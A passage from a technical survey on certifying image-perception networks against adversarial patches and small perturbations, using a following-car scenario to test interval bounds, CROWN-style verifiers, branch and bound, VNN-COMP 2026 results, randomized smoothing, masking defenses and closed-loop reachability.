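This bound is correct but too low to prove anything. It allows both units to output 2 at once, which is impossible because the sum unit outputs 2 only when $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, and the difference unit then outputs 0. Interval bounds don't account for both units depending on the same two pixels.

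Linear relaxation retains that connection. It replaces each ReLU with a straight line on the safe side of its graph, which leaves a formula in the pixel values. The tightest line above a ReLU with input between $l$ and $u$ joins the two ends of its graph:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

With limits of −2 and 2, the line is $z/2 + 1$. Substituting it for both units gives

$$m \ge 2.5 - \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1\right) - \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1\right) = 0.5 - x_1 \ge -0.5.$$

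The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the bound rises from −1.5 to −0.5. It is still negative, so the verifier has to report "unknown".

The big-M encoding leads to the same line, because MILP solvers begin by letting each $\delta$ take any value between 0 and 1, and the largest $y$ the constraints then allow lies on this line. Tight limits on each unit's input therefore matter even for exact methods. If the engineers had used −10 and 10 as the limits for both units, the encoding would still be exact, but the solver's first bound on the margin would be −8.5 instead of −0.5, and it would need more computation to close the gap.

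CROWN applies linear relaxation to deep networks, working backwards from the margin one layer at a time. It replaces each ReLU with a line, which lies above the ReLU's graph if the ReLU lowers the margin and below it if the ReLU raises the margin. It then substitutes the formulas of the previous layer, repeating this until only pixel values remain, and sets each pixel to its worst allowed value. The lines depend on the limits $l$ and $u$ of every hidden unit, which CROWN can find by running the same procedure on each unit first.

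Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how later versions improve on CROWN. α-CROWN adjusts the lines below the graph. Any line $\alpha z$ with a slope between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so the verifier can choose the slope that gives the best bound. For example, for $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - z/2$ with $z$ between −2 and 2, a slope of 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −1, while a slope of one half gives 0, the true minimum. α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used to train networks. It would not help in the two-pixel example, because both units lower the margin there and only the lines above the graph matter.

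### Branch and bound

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into parts and bound each one. It can divide the range of a pixel's values, or divide the set of images by whether a particular unit is on or off. If it splits on a unit, that unit is exactly linear within each part, so the verifier no longer needs to approximate it.

For the two-pixel example, branch and bound proceeds as follows:

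| Part of the set | Lower bound on the margin | Smallest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allowed changes | $0.5 - x_1$ | −0.5 | Split on the sum unit |
| Sum unit off | $1.5 - (x_1 - x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | Proved |
| Sum unit on | $1.5 - 1.5x_1 - 0.5x_2$ | −0.5 | Split on the difference unit |
| Sum unit on, difference unit off | $2.5 - (x_1 + x_2)$ | 0.5 | Proved |
| Both units on | $2.5 - 2x_1$ | 0.5 | Proved |

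Splitting on the sum unit closes the branch in which it is off. In the other branch, the bound is still −0.5 at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, where the real margin is 0.5. The gap arises because the difference unit outputs 0 at that point, but the line that bounds it from above allows an output of 1. Splitting on the difference unit removes this error and closes the remaining branches. The three proved parts cover the whole set, so the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere. It equals 0.5 at points such as $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$.

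Each bound in the table uses only the limits on the two pixels. A verifier can often get a better bound by also using the condition that defines the branch, and β-CROWN does this efficiently. Suppose the verifier needs a lower bound on $0.5 + x_1 + x_2$ in the branch where the sum unit is on. The pixel limits alone give −1.5. But $x_1 + x_2$ is never negative in this branch, so subtracting $\beta(x_1 + x_2)$ for any positive $\beta$ cannot raise the expression. With $\beta = 1$, the pixel terms cancel and the bound is 0.5.

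The verifier α,β-CROWN combines both improvements with branch and bound. It also uses cutting planes, extra inequalities that rule out impossible combinations of outputs. In the two-pixel example, the outputs of the two units never add up to more than 2. A verifier that found this inequality could prove a margin of 0.5 without splitting anything.

The size of the input set affects all these methods. If the two pixel changes range from $-r$ to $r$, interval bounds guarantee a margin of at least $2.5 - 4r$, linear relaxation guarantees at least $2.5 - 3r$, and the true minimum is $2.5 - 2r$. Interval bounds therefore prove robustness for $r$ below 0.625, and linear relaxation for $r$ below about 0.83. From about 0.83 up to 1.25, the network is still robust, but proving it requires branching or an exact encoding. At 1.25 and above, there are counterexamples.

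This is a problem for the patch that represents the lead vehicle's display. Verifiers can accept such a set unchanged, but a 60 by 60 colour display has 10,800 values, each of which can vary over the full range. Many units are therefore likely to be unstable, and their relaxations are likely to be loose.

### Missed, misplaced and misclassified boxes

An object detector must also put a box in the right place, and a box that is one pixel off is still useful. In *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) measure the overlap between the true and predicted boxes by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection counts as correct if the IoU exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and the class is right.

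Three kinds of attack can be written as queries to a verifier. To rule out misdetection, the verifier must prove that every real object has a predicted box that overlaps it enough. To rule out misclassification, it must also prove that the box has the right class. To rule out overdetection, such as a phantom stop sign, it must prove that every predicted box matches a real object of the same class.

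Many verifiers do not support division, so Elboher and colleagues rewrite the overlap condition. With $A_I$ for the area of the intersection and $A_U$ for the area of the union,

$$\frac{A_I}{A_U} > \tau \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad A_I - \tau A_U > 0.$$

They add layers to the end of the network that compute the left side of the second inequality, and the verifier then checks that it stays positive, as it would for a margin. The constraint is linear, as the paper describes it, only once the areas have been computed. An area is a width times a height, and both depend on the network's output. The verifier therefore also has to handle products, which the big-M encoding of a ReLU does not cover. The researchers used α,β-CROWN, which supports a wide range of nonlinear functions.

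To check for misclassification, the algorithm runs one query about the overlap and another about the class, each with a time limit. It reports the network as safe if both properties hold and unsafe if either fails. Otherwise, it doubles the time limit and tries again. A faster version first searches for attacks, then tries incomplete bounds, and runs the full procedure only if neither gives an answer.

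The threshold affects how useful the proof is. Suppose the true box around the lead vehicle is a square 60 pixels wide. At $\tau = 0.5$, a predicted box of the same size can be almost 20 pixels too far left or right and still pass. A centred box with sides 71% of the correct length also passes. If the car estimated distance from the size of this smaller box, it could judge a vehicle 12 metres away to be almost 17 metres away.

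Elboher and colleagues trained three detectors for scenes with one object: a handwritten digit, a traffic sign or a runway seen from an approaching aircraft. The networks have about 2 million to 17 million parameters and take images of 64 by 64 to 224 by 224 pixels. The runway detector's average IoU was only 0.52 on ordinary images, so even a small drop would put many of its boxes below a threshold of 0.5.

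Limiting the work to one object also excludes two attacks that matter to the following car. An attacker cannot make the road appear empty or add a phantom object beside a real one, because the network always outputs exactly one box. Both attacks are possible against a detector such as YOLOv2, because it generates hundreds of boxes and a later step discards most of them. The researchers leave that step to future work.

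### Keypoints with joint error limits

Some perception networks mark keypoints on an object, such as the nose and wingtips of an aircraft, and other software calculates the object's position and orientation from these points. Setting a separate error limit for each keypoint during verification can be needlessly strict.

Suppose the following car judged distance from the gap between the lead vehicle's two tail lights and could tolerate an error of 2 pixels in that gap. With separate limits, the verifier would have to show that neither light's estimated position is off by more than 1 pixel. These checks would fail if both positions were off by 3 pixels in the same direction, even though the gap would be exactly right. A joint limit on the difference between the two errors would allow this case.

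In *From Decoupled to Coupled*, Luo and Liu (2026) present what they call the first verification method with joint limits for this kind of network. Their network finds 23 keypoints on a parked aeroplane. For each one it produces a heatmap, an image whose brightest pixel marks the keypoint's location. The method first computes a set that contains every combination of heatmaps the network could produce for the input set. It then uses a MILP to search that set for a combination whose brightest pixels would break the joint limits. This MILP also uses big-M constraints, but its binary variables select heatmap pixels and record which limit is broken. If the MILP has no solution, the keypoints are certain to stay within the limits.

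The MILP starts with about 94,000 binary variables, one for each pixel of each heatmap, plus a few dozen for the limits. Removing pixels that can never be the brightest leaves about 50 variables on average when only the background changes, but several hundred or more when the changes overlap the aeroplane. Proofs take longer in the second case, averaging up to about four minutes.

In the following results, each image has one added object, such as a person or a vehicle, that does not overlap the aeroplane. The loosest limits allow rotation errors of up to 10 degrees and position errors of up to 4, 4 and 20 metres along the three axes. The sampling test ran the network on 100 random images from each input set, so its success rate is an upper limit on the rate a sound verifier should achieve, apart from chance.

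| Allowed pose error | Joint limits | Separate limits | Sampling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 99.5% | 47.5% | 100% |
| Half of that | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| One fifth | 71.6% | 0% | 100% |
| One tenth | 10.3% | 0% | 88.7% |

Joint limits proved more cases than separate limits at every setting, but at the tightest setting they proved only about a tenth of the cases, far fewer than passed the sampling test. When the added objects overlapped the aeroplane and the input set used four of them, joint limits proved 51.6% of cases even at the loosest setting, against 31.0% with separate limits.

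A solution to Luo and Liu's MILP may be spurious, because the set of heatmaps includes some that the network cannot produce. They therefore treat the result as "unknown" in the body of the paper, although their abstract states that a solution provides a counterexample. Their proof of soundness covers the keypoints. They derive the keypoint limits from the allowed pose error using a linear approximation, so a proof about keypoints does not strictly guarantee that the aeroplane's calculated pose stays within the allowed error.

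The input set is also unusual. It contains the original image, up to four altered versions, and every weighted average of these. The average of an image with a person and the same image without one shows a half-transparent person. If each of the four versions adds a different object in a different place, the set includes images with faint traces of all four objects, but none in which two are fully visible. It also leaves out images in which the person has taken one step to the side. An attacker who can move could easily produce images outside this set.

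### What verifiers could solve in 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each problem, or instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect result. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks, so the maximum total score was 2,400.

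α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points, followed by Vibecheck with 2,278.6, PyRAT with 1,813.6, NeuralSAT with 1,725.5 and NNV with 1,149.5. CORA, Bright, n2v, SuperSimple, ACT, nnenum, SobolBox and Agate took the remaining places. α,β-CROWN had also come first the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. In 2026, NeuralSAT would have finished third if it had not lost points for incorrect or unsupported answers.

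The 2026 report mentions eleven teams but lists thirteen tools, probably because Vanderbilt submitted two (NNV and n2v) and so did Stony Brook (nnenum and Vibecheck). Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it came within 3% of the winner's score.

Comparing SuperSimple with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple searches for an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, but doesn't use branch and bound. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, while α,β-CROWN solved 3,164. On the YOLO benchmark, SuperSimple proved 8 of the 72 instances and α,β-CROWN proved 66. SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, which explains part of the gap.

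The following results of α,β-CROWN on six vision benchmarks come from Ladner and colleagues:

| Benchmark | Network parameters | Input values | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 | 80% |
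| YOLO | – | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 | 91.7% |
| CCTSDB | 100,000 | 2 | 11 | 28 | 0 | 100% |
| Metaroom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 | 99% |

A high share of solved instances does not mean that the networks are robust. On the traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the instances, all by finding counterexamples. No tool proved any of these networks robust on any of the test images. On CCTSDB, a traffic-sign detection benchmark in the competition's smaller extended track, four tools solved all 39 instances, and 28 of the results were counterexamples.

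A network's size also doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG-16, an image classifier, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all its instances. Some of those instances allow changes to only a single pixel, and others to all 150,528 values. The report doesn't give the size of the changes, so we can't infer much about VGG-16's robustness from the perfect score.

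The transformers are difficult for other reasons. They multiply values that both depend on the image, and straight lines only approximate such products. The benchmark's designers had also removed every image that a CROWN-like method could verify easily and every image for which they had found an attack, so the 61.5% is the success rate on difficult cases. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, but this result deserves suspicion because a tool that always answered "proved" would do just as well on a benchmark with almost no known counterexamples, and ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

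### What the input sets mean on the road

The transformers classify images of 32 by 32 pixels, and the perturbation bound is 1/255, so each colour value can move up or down by at most one step on its scale of 0 to 255. Changes this small could represent a very slight change in exposure or a little sensor noise, but not a new picture on the lead vehicle's display.

A larger bound makes it harder to train a network that is both accurate and provably robust. Another benchmark in the competition uses networks trained to be easy to verify. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, one such network classified 83.5% of the unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of two steps. For a network of the same design trained for changes of eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Even on networks trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN ran out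 of time on 2,994 of 60,000 attempts across six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

The traffic-sign instances allow changes of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, apparently in the same steps. They use binary networks, which save computing power by restricting most weights, and in some cases the values passed between layers, to +1 or −1. Slight fading or light shade might stay within the larger bounds, but a sticker would not.

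The YOLO benchmark tests a reduced version of YOLOv2 on 52 by 52 images in which every pixel can change by a bounded amount. The property holds if at least one box still reports the object with enough confidence, so it does not rule out extra boxes for objects that are not there. If the image from the earlier example were shrunk to this size, its 60-pixel display would be about five pixels wide. The competition report is inconsistent about the size of this network, since it lists at most 308 inputs but the image alone has 8,112 values.

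For CCTSDB, the report lists two input values but does not explain what they represent. The VGG-16 instances alter randomly chosen pixels. Scattered pixels resemble faults in a camera sensor more than a picture on a screen, which fills one connected region.

Metaroom comes closest to modelling an attacker who moves. Its networks recognise objects in indoor scenes while the camera shifts along one axis or turns about another. The designers used a detailed three-dimensional scan of each room to compute the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement. The verified set contains all images within those limits, so it includes every view that the scan predicts for the movement. It also includes many images that no camera could record, because the pixels can vary independently.

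The movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre in either direction or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. At that size, covering one metre of travel along a single axis would take 50,000 proofs. Since the tools solved nearly every instance, they could probably handle somewhat larger movements. But the lead vehicle can change both its distance and its position in the lane. Covering one square metre of road at the same spacing would take 2.5 billion proofs, not counting those needed for rotation or changes to the picture on its display.

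## Certificates based on random noise and on masking

Formal verifiers follow a network's arithmetic layer by layer, which takes too long for many large networks. Another family of methods uses only the network's outputs. These methods run the network on many altered copies of one image, combine the answers by a voting rule, and prove a limit on how far an attacker could shift the vote. The certificate covers the network and the voting rule together, so a car that relies on it has to use the same rule when it drives.

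### Majority votes under random noise

Randomized smoothing runs a network on copies of an image altered with random noise. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) start from an image $x$ whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. To every value they add a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the network returns most often under such noise.

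Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed answer then stays the same for every change to the image that is smaller than the radius

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The size of a change here is its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33.

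To prove this for two classes, Cohen and colleagues identify the network that is easiest to fool among all those that return the right class with probability $p_A$. This network has a straight boundary between the classes, at right angles to the attacker's change. If $p_A$ is 0.99, the boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations from the original image, and the attacker has to move the image to the boundary before the right class loses its majority. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the distance is $0.25 \times 2.33$, or about 0.58. The formula gives the same result for $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$.

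Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the algorithm estimates it:

1. Run the network on 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often the candidate appears.
3. Compute a lower bound on $p_A$ from this count, by a method that sets the bound too high at most 0.1% of the time.
4. Set $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$, its largest possible value, and compute the radius. If the lower bound on $p_A$ is not above one half, abstain.

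If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99 and the radius is again about 0.58. Even if all of them agree, the radius cannot exceed about 0.95 at this noise level, because the lower bound from a finite sample is always below 1.

The confidence level comes from the third step. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, whatever the attacker does. But a car that certified 20 frames a second would issue 72,000 certificates an hour, and the guarantee allows an average of up to 72 of those to be wrong.

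Smoothing scales to large networks because the proof assumes nothing about them and the algorithm only has to run them. In 2019, it was the only certified defence shown to work on full-size images from ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes. However, certification takes a lot of computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image, during which a car at 30 miles per hour would travel about 1.5 kilometres. A prediction without a certificate, from 100 noisy copies of the image, took 0.15 seconds, three times as long as a control loop running 20 times a second allows. Faster hardware would narrow this gap.

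The classifier also abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain much more often by moving an image to just inside the certified radius, where the top two classes are almost tied. This doesn't violate the certificate, but it leaves the car without a classification.

On ImageNet, the best classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and classified 67% of unaltered images correctly. For a radius of 3, the figures were 12% and 44%. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised the certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 56% by including adversarial examples in training.

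### A radius of 0.58 against a display

The 60 by 60 display on the lead vehicle has 10,800 colour values. If it goes from black to white, each value changes by 1 and the image changes by a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{10{,}800}$, or about 104. Whatever the display normally shows, the attacker can change every value by at least 0.5, and so the whole image by at least 52. A certificate with a radius of 0.58 is therefore far too small to cover what the attacker can do with the display. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of up to about 1.4 steps on the scale of 0 to 255.

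More noise would not solve this. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, certifying a radius of 104 would require a $\sigma$ of about 27. That is about 27 times the range of a pixel value, and no network could recognise anything in such an image.

The radius is small even compared with the perturbation bounds that formal verifiers use. Changing every value in a 640 by 480 colour frame by one step produces a perturbation with a norm of about 3.8. The certificate would not cover this change, though it would cover a somewhat larger change to a few pixels.

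### Noise in the camera's position

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that extends smoothing to differently shaped sets of changes. For an attacker who moves, the useful extension is to add the noise to the camera's position. The theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies directly, because it holds for any function from a list of numbers to a class. Here the numbers are the camera's coordinates, and the function computes the image from them and then runs the network on it.

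The same formula then gives a distance in metres. With a standard deviation of 0.25 metres and a $p_A$ of 0.99, the smoothed classifier would keep its answer for any displacement of up to 0.58 metres. Covering that distance along one axis would take about 58,000 formal proofs of the size used in the Metaroom benchmark. The value of $p_A$ is assumed, and a real network might do much worse under noise of this size.

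To take the vote while driving, the car needs the images its camera would have captured from thousands of nearby positions, but it has only one frame. Software can compute the view after a small rotation from that frame, except at the edges. But a sideways shift uncovers surfaces that the frame does not show, so the car would need a three-dimensional model of the scene. The certificate does not cover errors in that model.

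Such a certificate covers only camera movement through an otherwise unchanged scene. If the lead vehicle drifts sideways while the road stays still, the image changes in a different way, and engineers would have to add noise to that vehicle's position too. The picture on the vehicle's display must also stay fixed. The certificate suits answers that should stay the same when the camera moves, such as "vehicle ahead", but not distance estimates, which should change when the camera moves half a metre closer.

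### Voting over image bands

A patch changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest alone, so a classifier can defend against it by classifying different parts of the image separately and taking a vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, cut an image into overlapping vertical bands. A network classifies one band at a time, with the rest of the image blanked out, and the class with the most votes becomes the final prediction.

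The paper's example uses images 32 pixels wide and bands 4 pixels wide. A band can start at any of the 32 columns and wraps around at the edge, so there are 32 votes. A patch 5 pixels wide touches $5 + 4 - 1 = 8$ bands, wherever it is. In the worst case, the attacker moves 8 votes from the leading class to one rival, which shrinks the lead by 16. If the vote is 25 to 5, the worst attack makes it 17 to 13, and the answer doesn't change. If the lead is 14, the attacker could change the answer.

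Because 32 runs cover every band, this vote needs no random sampling and the certificate holds with certainty. On CIFAR-10, with patches of 5 by 5 pixels, the method had a certified accuracy of 57.6% and classified 83.8% of unaltered images correctly. The corresponding figures for an earlier defence based on interval bounds were 30.3% and 47.8%. On ImageNet, with patches of 42 by 42 pixels, the figures for band voting fell to 13.9% and 44.6%.

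Road scenes are harder still because the vehicle fills so little of the frame. From 12 metres, a car 1.8 metres wide would appear about 83 pixels wide in the 640-pixel image. With bands 25 pixels wide, 107 of the 640 bands show part of the car. The display touches 84 bands, so the car would need a lead of about 168 votes, which it can't reach if only the bands that show it vote for it.

### Double masking

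PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) is designed to work with any image classifier. It hides a small part of the image and keeps the rest, using a fixed set of masks, by default 36 in a six-by-six grid. The masks are large enough that at least one completely covers the attacker's patch, wherever it is.

Suppose the display makes the network report an empty road. PatchCleanser applies each mask in turn and compares the 36 answers. At least one mask covers the whole display, and with that mask the network answers "vehicle" if it can recognise the partly hidden vehicle. The answers then disagree, so the method takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and combines it with every mask in the set. If every second-round answer matches that mask's first-round answer, the method returns that answer. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

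The certificate requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. With 36 masks, that makes 666 runs. If all of them are correct, a patch cannot cause a wrong result:

- The first round cannot agree on a wrong answer, because the mask that covers the patch produces the right one.
- A wrong minority answer cannot survive the second round, because one of the second masks covers the patch and brings back the right answer.
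- If the majority is wrong, the right answer is in the minority. The mask that covers the patch leaves a clean image, so all its second-round answers are right and the method returns it.

On ImageNet, for one square patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser had a certified accuracy of 62.1% and classified 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. PatchGuard, the best earlier method in the comparison, had a certified accuracy of 26.0%. The full version of PatchCleanser took 0.67 seconds per image. Using fewer, larger masks cut this to 0.08 seconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

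The requirement to recognise an object under two masks is a serious obstacle for the following car. For a 640 by 480 frame and a 60-pixel display, PatchCleanser's formula gives masks of 156 by 130 pixels, each large enough to hide the entire lead vehicle. A much finer grid would allow masks barely larger than the display, but two of them side by side would still cover most of a vehicle 83 pixels wide. The network would have to recognise the vehicle from what remained, such as the wheels or the roof.

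### Traffic signs and later masking methods

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* when they applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Two ordinary networks each classified at least 97.9% of the clean signs correctly without the defence, but their certified accuracies were 1.7% and 4.8%. The masks over the centre of a sign hide the symbol that identifies it. With any one of the four central masks in place, the smaller network misclassified 50% to 59% of the images. With this network, PatchCleanser certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

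Training the networks on signs hidden by pairs of PatchCleanser's masks raised the certified accuracies to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on clean signs with the defence by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. The researchers trained each network once and tested it on 2,000 images with digital patches, so the results do not yet show how well the defence works against a printed sticker.

Better training also helps on ImageNet. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) kept PatchCleanser's certificate and changed how the network learns to handle hidden regions. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, quote 64.9% for MSGreedyCutout, a training method of this kind, and claim 75.5% for their own. The reported results for a 2% patch on ImageNet are:

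| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Reported certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Band voting | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| PatchGuard | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| PatchCleanser | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| MSGreedyCutout | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| CertMask | 84.5% | 75.5% |

The last figure should not count as a certified accuracy. CertMask uses one round of masks, placed so that exactly $k$ of them cover any patch. The published proofs apply only to this placement. If the predictions on the masked images disagree and some class appears exactly $k$ times, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class.

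An attacker could get around this rule by leaving one extra copy correct. Suppose six of 36 masks cover the patch. Those six copies give the right answer, and the attacker can influence the other 30. If all 30 are wrong, the right class has exactly six votes and wins. If the attacker leaves one of the 30 correct, the right class has seven votes, the special rule no longer applies, and the other 29 form the majority. Such a patch may be hard to design, but a certificate has to rule it out. PatchCleanser's second round rules it out, so the 64.9% for MSGreedyCutout is the best figure in the table that a sound argument supports.

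Engineers compute certified accuracy on clean, labelled test images, but a car on the road cannot determine whether a frame is clean. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *MRCert* that earlier masking methods can never certify a frame in which a patch is already fooling the network. These methods certify a frame as received only if every masked prediction matches the unmasked one. In a successful attack the unmasked prediction is wrong and covering the patch restores the correct one, so the predictions never all match. PatchCleanser may still recover the correct prediction, but the car cannot determine whether the guarantee applied.

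Zhou and colleagues solve this by testing up to four masks at once, which lets their method distinguish clean frames from patched ones. They report a certified accuracy of 35.1% on ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide. A car would need this kind of guarantee for patched images while driving, and it is much harder to obtain than a certificate for a clean test image.

A weaker kind of certificate guarantees only that the system will detect an attack. When Xiang and colleagues ran such a method, Minority Reports, with PatchCleanser's masks, its certified accuracy reached 74.3%. However, an attacker can keep the alarm on permanently, which leaves a car without a human driver with no prediction to use. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tested several defences of this kind against actual attacks. In one comparison, their success rates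 ranged from 6.4% to 94%.

### Certificates for object detectors

Certified defences for detectors are older and narrower. *DetectorGuard* (2021) claims the first provable robustness for detectors against patches that hide objects. It adapts a robust image classifier to check whether the detector's boxes account for the objects in the scene. The evaluation included KITTI, a set of images recorded from a car. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) runs an ordinary detector on masked copies of the image and does not need to know the patch's shape, size or position in advance. It certifies objects individually, so in one frame the car might have a guarantee for a parked van but none for the vehicle ahead.

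Both defences address hiding attacks, the most dangerous kind for the following car. Neither is designed to stop a display from creating a phantom stop sign or from shrinking the box around the vehicle so that it seems further away.

### The assumptions behind a patch certificate

PatchCleanser needs an upper limit on the size of the patch before it can choose its masks. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) criticises band voting for the same requirement and calls for defences that work without this information. The lead vehicle can exceed the limit by braking, which makes its display larger in the image. Engineers could plan for the larger size, but certified accuracy would be lower. On ImageNet images 224 pixels wide, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell to 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide and to 20.5% for one of 112 pixels.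 Its accuracy on clean images stayed above 80%, so a test without an attacker would hardly reveal the loss.

Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, it was 68.2% for a square patch covering 1% of the image and 49.8% when the attacker could use any rectangle of that area. It was 63.2% for one patch covering 2% and 45.8% for two patches of 1% each. With two patches, the certificate requires correct answers under every combination of up to four masks. For a set of 36 masks, this takes 66,711 runs, compared with 666 for one patch. A certificate for a single patch would not have covered the two simulated pedestrians who each wore half of a pattern. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) raises a similar objection for medical images, where the disturbances can be irregular and scattered over several regions.

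The certificates also require every pixel outside the patch to stay exactly the same, but a bright display lights up the wet road below it. Levine and Feizi point out that band voting gives no guarantee against small changes to the whole image, because these affect all the votes at once. In their tests, such an attack reduced the accuracy of band voting somewhat more than that of an undefended network. For PatchCleanser, engineers could in principle close the gap with a formal verifier, but they would need 666 proofs per frame, one for each masked copy, showing that the network answers correctly even when every remaining pixel changes slightly.

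Finally, each certificate applies to a single frame. The certified accuracy of 62.1% is the share of ImageNet test images that PatchCleanser classified correctly and could certify, and Xiang and colleagues say they don't aim to guarantee the answer for individual images met in use. PatchCleanser classified another 21.8% of the test images correctly but could not certify them. Not all of those images are vulnerable, but an attacker who drives ahead of the car for several minutes can keep trying until the car's camera captures a frame that is.

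For video, Xiang and colleagues suggest saving time by running the defence on only some frames. That may be reasonable against a printed sticker, which looks the same in every frame. But the lead vehicle can change its picture within a frame or two, so a pattern could appear and disappear between two protected frames.

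## Verifying camera, network and controller together over time

A certificate for one frame covers only the network's output. Whether the following car stays in its lane also depends on how its controller uses that output and where the car is when the next frame arrives. Closed-loop verification therefore treats the camera, network, controller and vehicle as one system.

### How much error a car can tolerate

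Suppose the car is $x$ metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and its perception network estimates this offset as $\hat{x}$. At each step, the controller moves the car back by half the estimated offset:

$$x' = x - 0.5\,\hat{x}.$$

The car must stay within 1 metre of the centre. If the estimate is never off by more than $e$ metres, then

$$|x'| \le 0.5\,|x| + 0.5\,e.$$

Starting from 0.8 metres with $e = 0.3$, the bound falls to 0.55, 0.43 and 0.36 metres, and approaches 0.3. The car stays in its lane even if the network is wrong in every frame. A single-frame verifier with an error limit of 0.1 metres would report violations that do no harm here.

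A robust frame doesn't guarantee safety either. If engineers prove that the error is at most 0.3 metres for the frame at 0.8 metres, they know that the next step will take the car to between 0.25 and 0.55 metres. But the camera then captures a new frame, which the proof does not cover. A badly designed controller can be unsafe even with perfect perception. If the controller moved the car by 2.5 times the estimated offset, a car 0.8 metres right of centre would end up 1.2 metres left of centre.

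### Computing the reachable set

To verify the closed loop, engineers need a set of initial states $X_0$, a set of unsafe states, the network and controller $u$, and the dynamics $f$, which give the next state for each state and action. They also need an image model $g$, a mathematical stand-in for the camera that gives the possible images for each state of the world. The reachable set then grows step by step:

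$$X_{t+1} = \{\, f(s, u(g(s,z))) \;:\; s \in X_t,\; z \in Z \,\}.$$

Here $z$ stands for anything that can change the image without changing the state. If none of the sets up to the final step contains an unsafe state, the modelled system is safe through that step. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses this formulation with lighting and weather as $z$. It lets $z$ take a new value at every step, so a proof covers every sequence of conditions.

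Tools can rarely compute these sets exactly, so they use bound propagation to compute larger sets, usually boxes, that are certain to contain the true ones. The boxes can easily become too large. For example, if the car's offset is between −0.8 and 0.8 metres and $e$ is 0.3, the estimate is between −1.1 and 1.1. Interval bounds, which treat the two ranges as unrelated, put the next offset between −1.35 and 1.35, which is too loose to prove that the car stays in its lane.

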